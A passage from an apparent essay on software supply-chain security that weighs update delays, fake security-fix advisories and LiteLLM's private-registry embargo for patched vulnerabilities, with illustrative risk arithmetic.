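The usual compromise is to delay ordinary updates and let security fixes through. Dependabot, for example, lets an operator set a waiting period for routine updates that doesn't apply to updates that fix a listed vulnerability.

An exception like this is only as reliable as whatever marks a version as a security fix. If release notes are enough to qualify, an attacker who can publish a malicious version can write "critical security fix" in the notes and reach the most careful users first. An advisory on the project's own page is not much more reliable. In October, the attackers held a token with all the rights of LiteLLM's GitHub owner, so they could probably have published a false advisory that recommended their own version.

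GitHub reviews advisories before they trigger Dependabot alerts, which makes this harder. But LiteLLM and LMDeploy users waited three to four days for their advisories to reach the main database. Operators can accept some of the delay to get the protection of that review, or watch the advisory pages of their few most exposed components and check the advisories themselves.

Attackers can also exploit a genuine advisory by publishing malware while everyone is hurrying to update. An operator who asks for the latest version will then get the malware. The exception should therefore cover only the exact version that the advisory names, preferably a patch to the release line already in use. Such a patch changes little else, so it is easier to compare with the public source code.

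Even an urgent fix can wait a few hours. A four-hour hold on new releases would have lasted longer than either malicious LiteLLM release was available. If the hold had started at the LMDeploy alert, a team could still have installed the fix eight and a half hours before the first attack on Sysdig's decoy. During the hold, a team could install the fix on a test machine with no real keys and watch what it tries to contact. Most small teams don't have someone available at all hours, so they would need to automate the hold, the test and the installation.

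### LiteLLM's private registry

LiteLLM decided to keep repaired code private for a while, as well as delaying the advisory, to give some users a head start on attackers. LiteLLM (2026) explains that anyone can now ask an AI model to identify the flaw that a public patch repairs. The company assumes that "attack traffic, that previously followed advisories, now follows releases", so delaying the advisory no longer helps much if the repaired code is already public.

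The trial began on 6 October with a flaw that could let a stranger become an administrator of the gateway and, in some configurations, run code on its host. LiteLLM tried to notify every enterprise customer and gave them credentials for a private registry containing patched versions. It published the fixes and the advisory on 27 October. The embargo lasted three weeks, one more than planned, because the company struggled to make sure customers knew about the fix and had installed it.

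The company calls the trial a success but acknowledges that staff had to build, test and publish every release twice, and that the release engineers spent most of the three weeks fixing older versions. LiteLLM has since opened a permanent registry for fixes to its most severe vulnerabilities.

Enterprise customers have access, but in October LiteLLM was still considering how to include people who use the free version. LiteLLM aims its enterprise licence at organisations with at least 100 users or ten AI applications in production, so a ten-person company is well outside the intended market.

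The obvious objection is that the registry leaves everyone else exposed for longer. It didn't apply to the trial, because that flaw affected only installations with an enterprise licence. It will apply to any flaw in the free version that LiteLLM repairs privately first. Free users still have to race attackers to install the fix once it is public, only the race starts three weeks later. Until then they have no fix at all, and somebody else may find the flaw. If the chance of that were 1% a day, the risk over 21 days would be:

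1 − 0.99²¹ ≈ 19%

If the chance of someone else finding the flaw were 1% a day, it would be 13% over the planned two weeks. The 1% is only an illustration, but the risk is real, since other people have already patched some of the flaws Claude found before Anthropic reported them. Better AI models help attackers understand a patch faster, which strengthens LiteLLM's argument for secrecy, but they also make attackers more likely to find the flaw without the patch, which weakens it.

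The embargo could still reduce total harm if enterprise gateways hold most of the valuable keys. But free users who install every fix within a day lose the most, because they would have been safe almost immediately under the old system and now have to wait with everyone else.

The fix may not stay secret. A customer can compare the old and new Python files to find it, and so can anyone who breaks into a customer's network. Attackers also held the token of LiteLLM's GitHub owner during the trial, from 10 October. If the unpublished fix was in one of the company's GitHub repositories, they could probably have read it, though there is no public evidence that they did.

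Linux distributors have long shared early warnings through a private mailing list, with secrecy normally limited to 14 days. They use that time to prepare updates for all their users, paying or not. LiteLLM could adopt a similar limit and publish immediately if anyone sees an attack. It could also tell free users that a fix for a severe flaw is coming and that they should take their gateways off the public internet until then. The warning would give attackers a hint, but a patch would reveal much more.

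### When an early finding is worth more

If a reviewer finds a flaw before release, the maker can fix it without issuing an advisory that attackers could study or an update that operators could miss. After release, a fix protects only the operators who install it in time, and disclosing the flaw can briefly increase the risk to the rest.

Suppose a flaw affects 10,000 public servers, and a third of them, about 3,300, still lack the fix when attackers start using the advisory. If the maker had said nothing, and attackers had a constant 1% chance each day of finding the flaw themselves, the expected number of servers exposed would have been 100 after one day and about 3,300 after 40 days. After that, silence would be the worse choice, and each additional server updated would strengthen the case for publishing. Looking for flaws in released software is therefore still worthwhile, but finding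 them before release avoids having to choose between publishing and staying silent.

Attackers have the smallest advantage with hosted services. When outside researchers reported the flaw that opened LiteLLM's management pages, the company updated its own cloud service before publishing the advisory, so those customers didn't have to install anything. Attackers have a much larger advantage with software that thousands of users install by hand, and with firmware, which operators often hesitate to update because a failed update can disable the machine. Copied code, as in ShadowMQ, is even harder to fix.

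A maker with little time to review each release should start with changes to code that people can reach without credentials. LiteLLM's database flaw first appeared in version 1.81.16, in the code that checks a user's key, which has to handle requests from people who don't have one. Reviewing the changes to that code before the release would have taken far less work than getting every operator to install the fixed version, 1.83.7.
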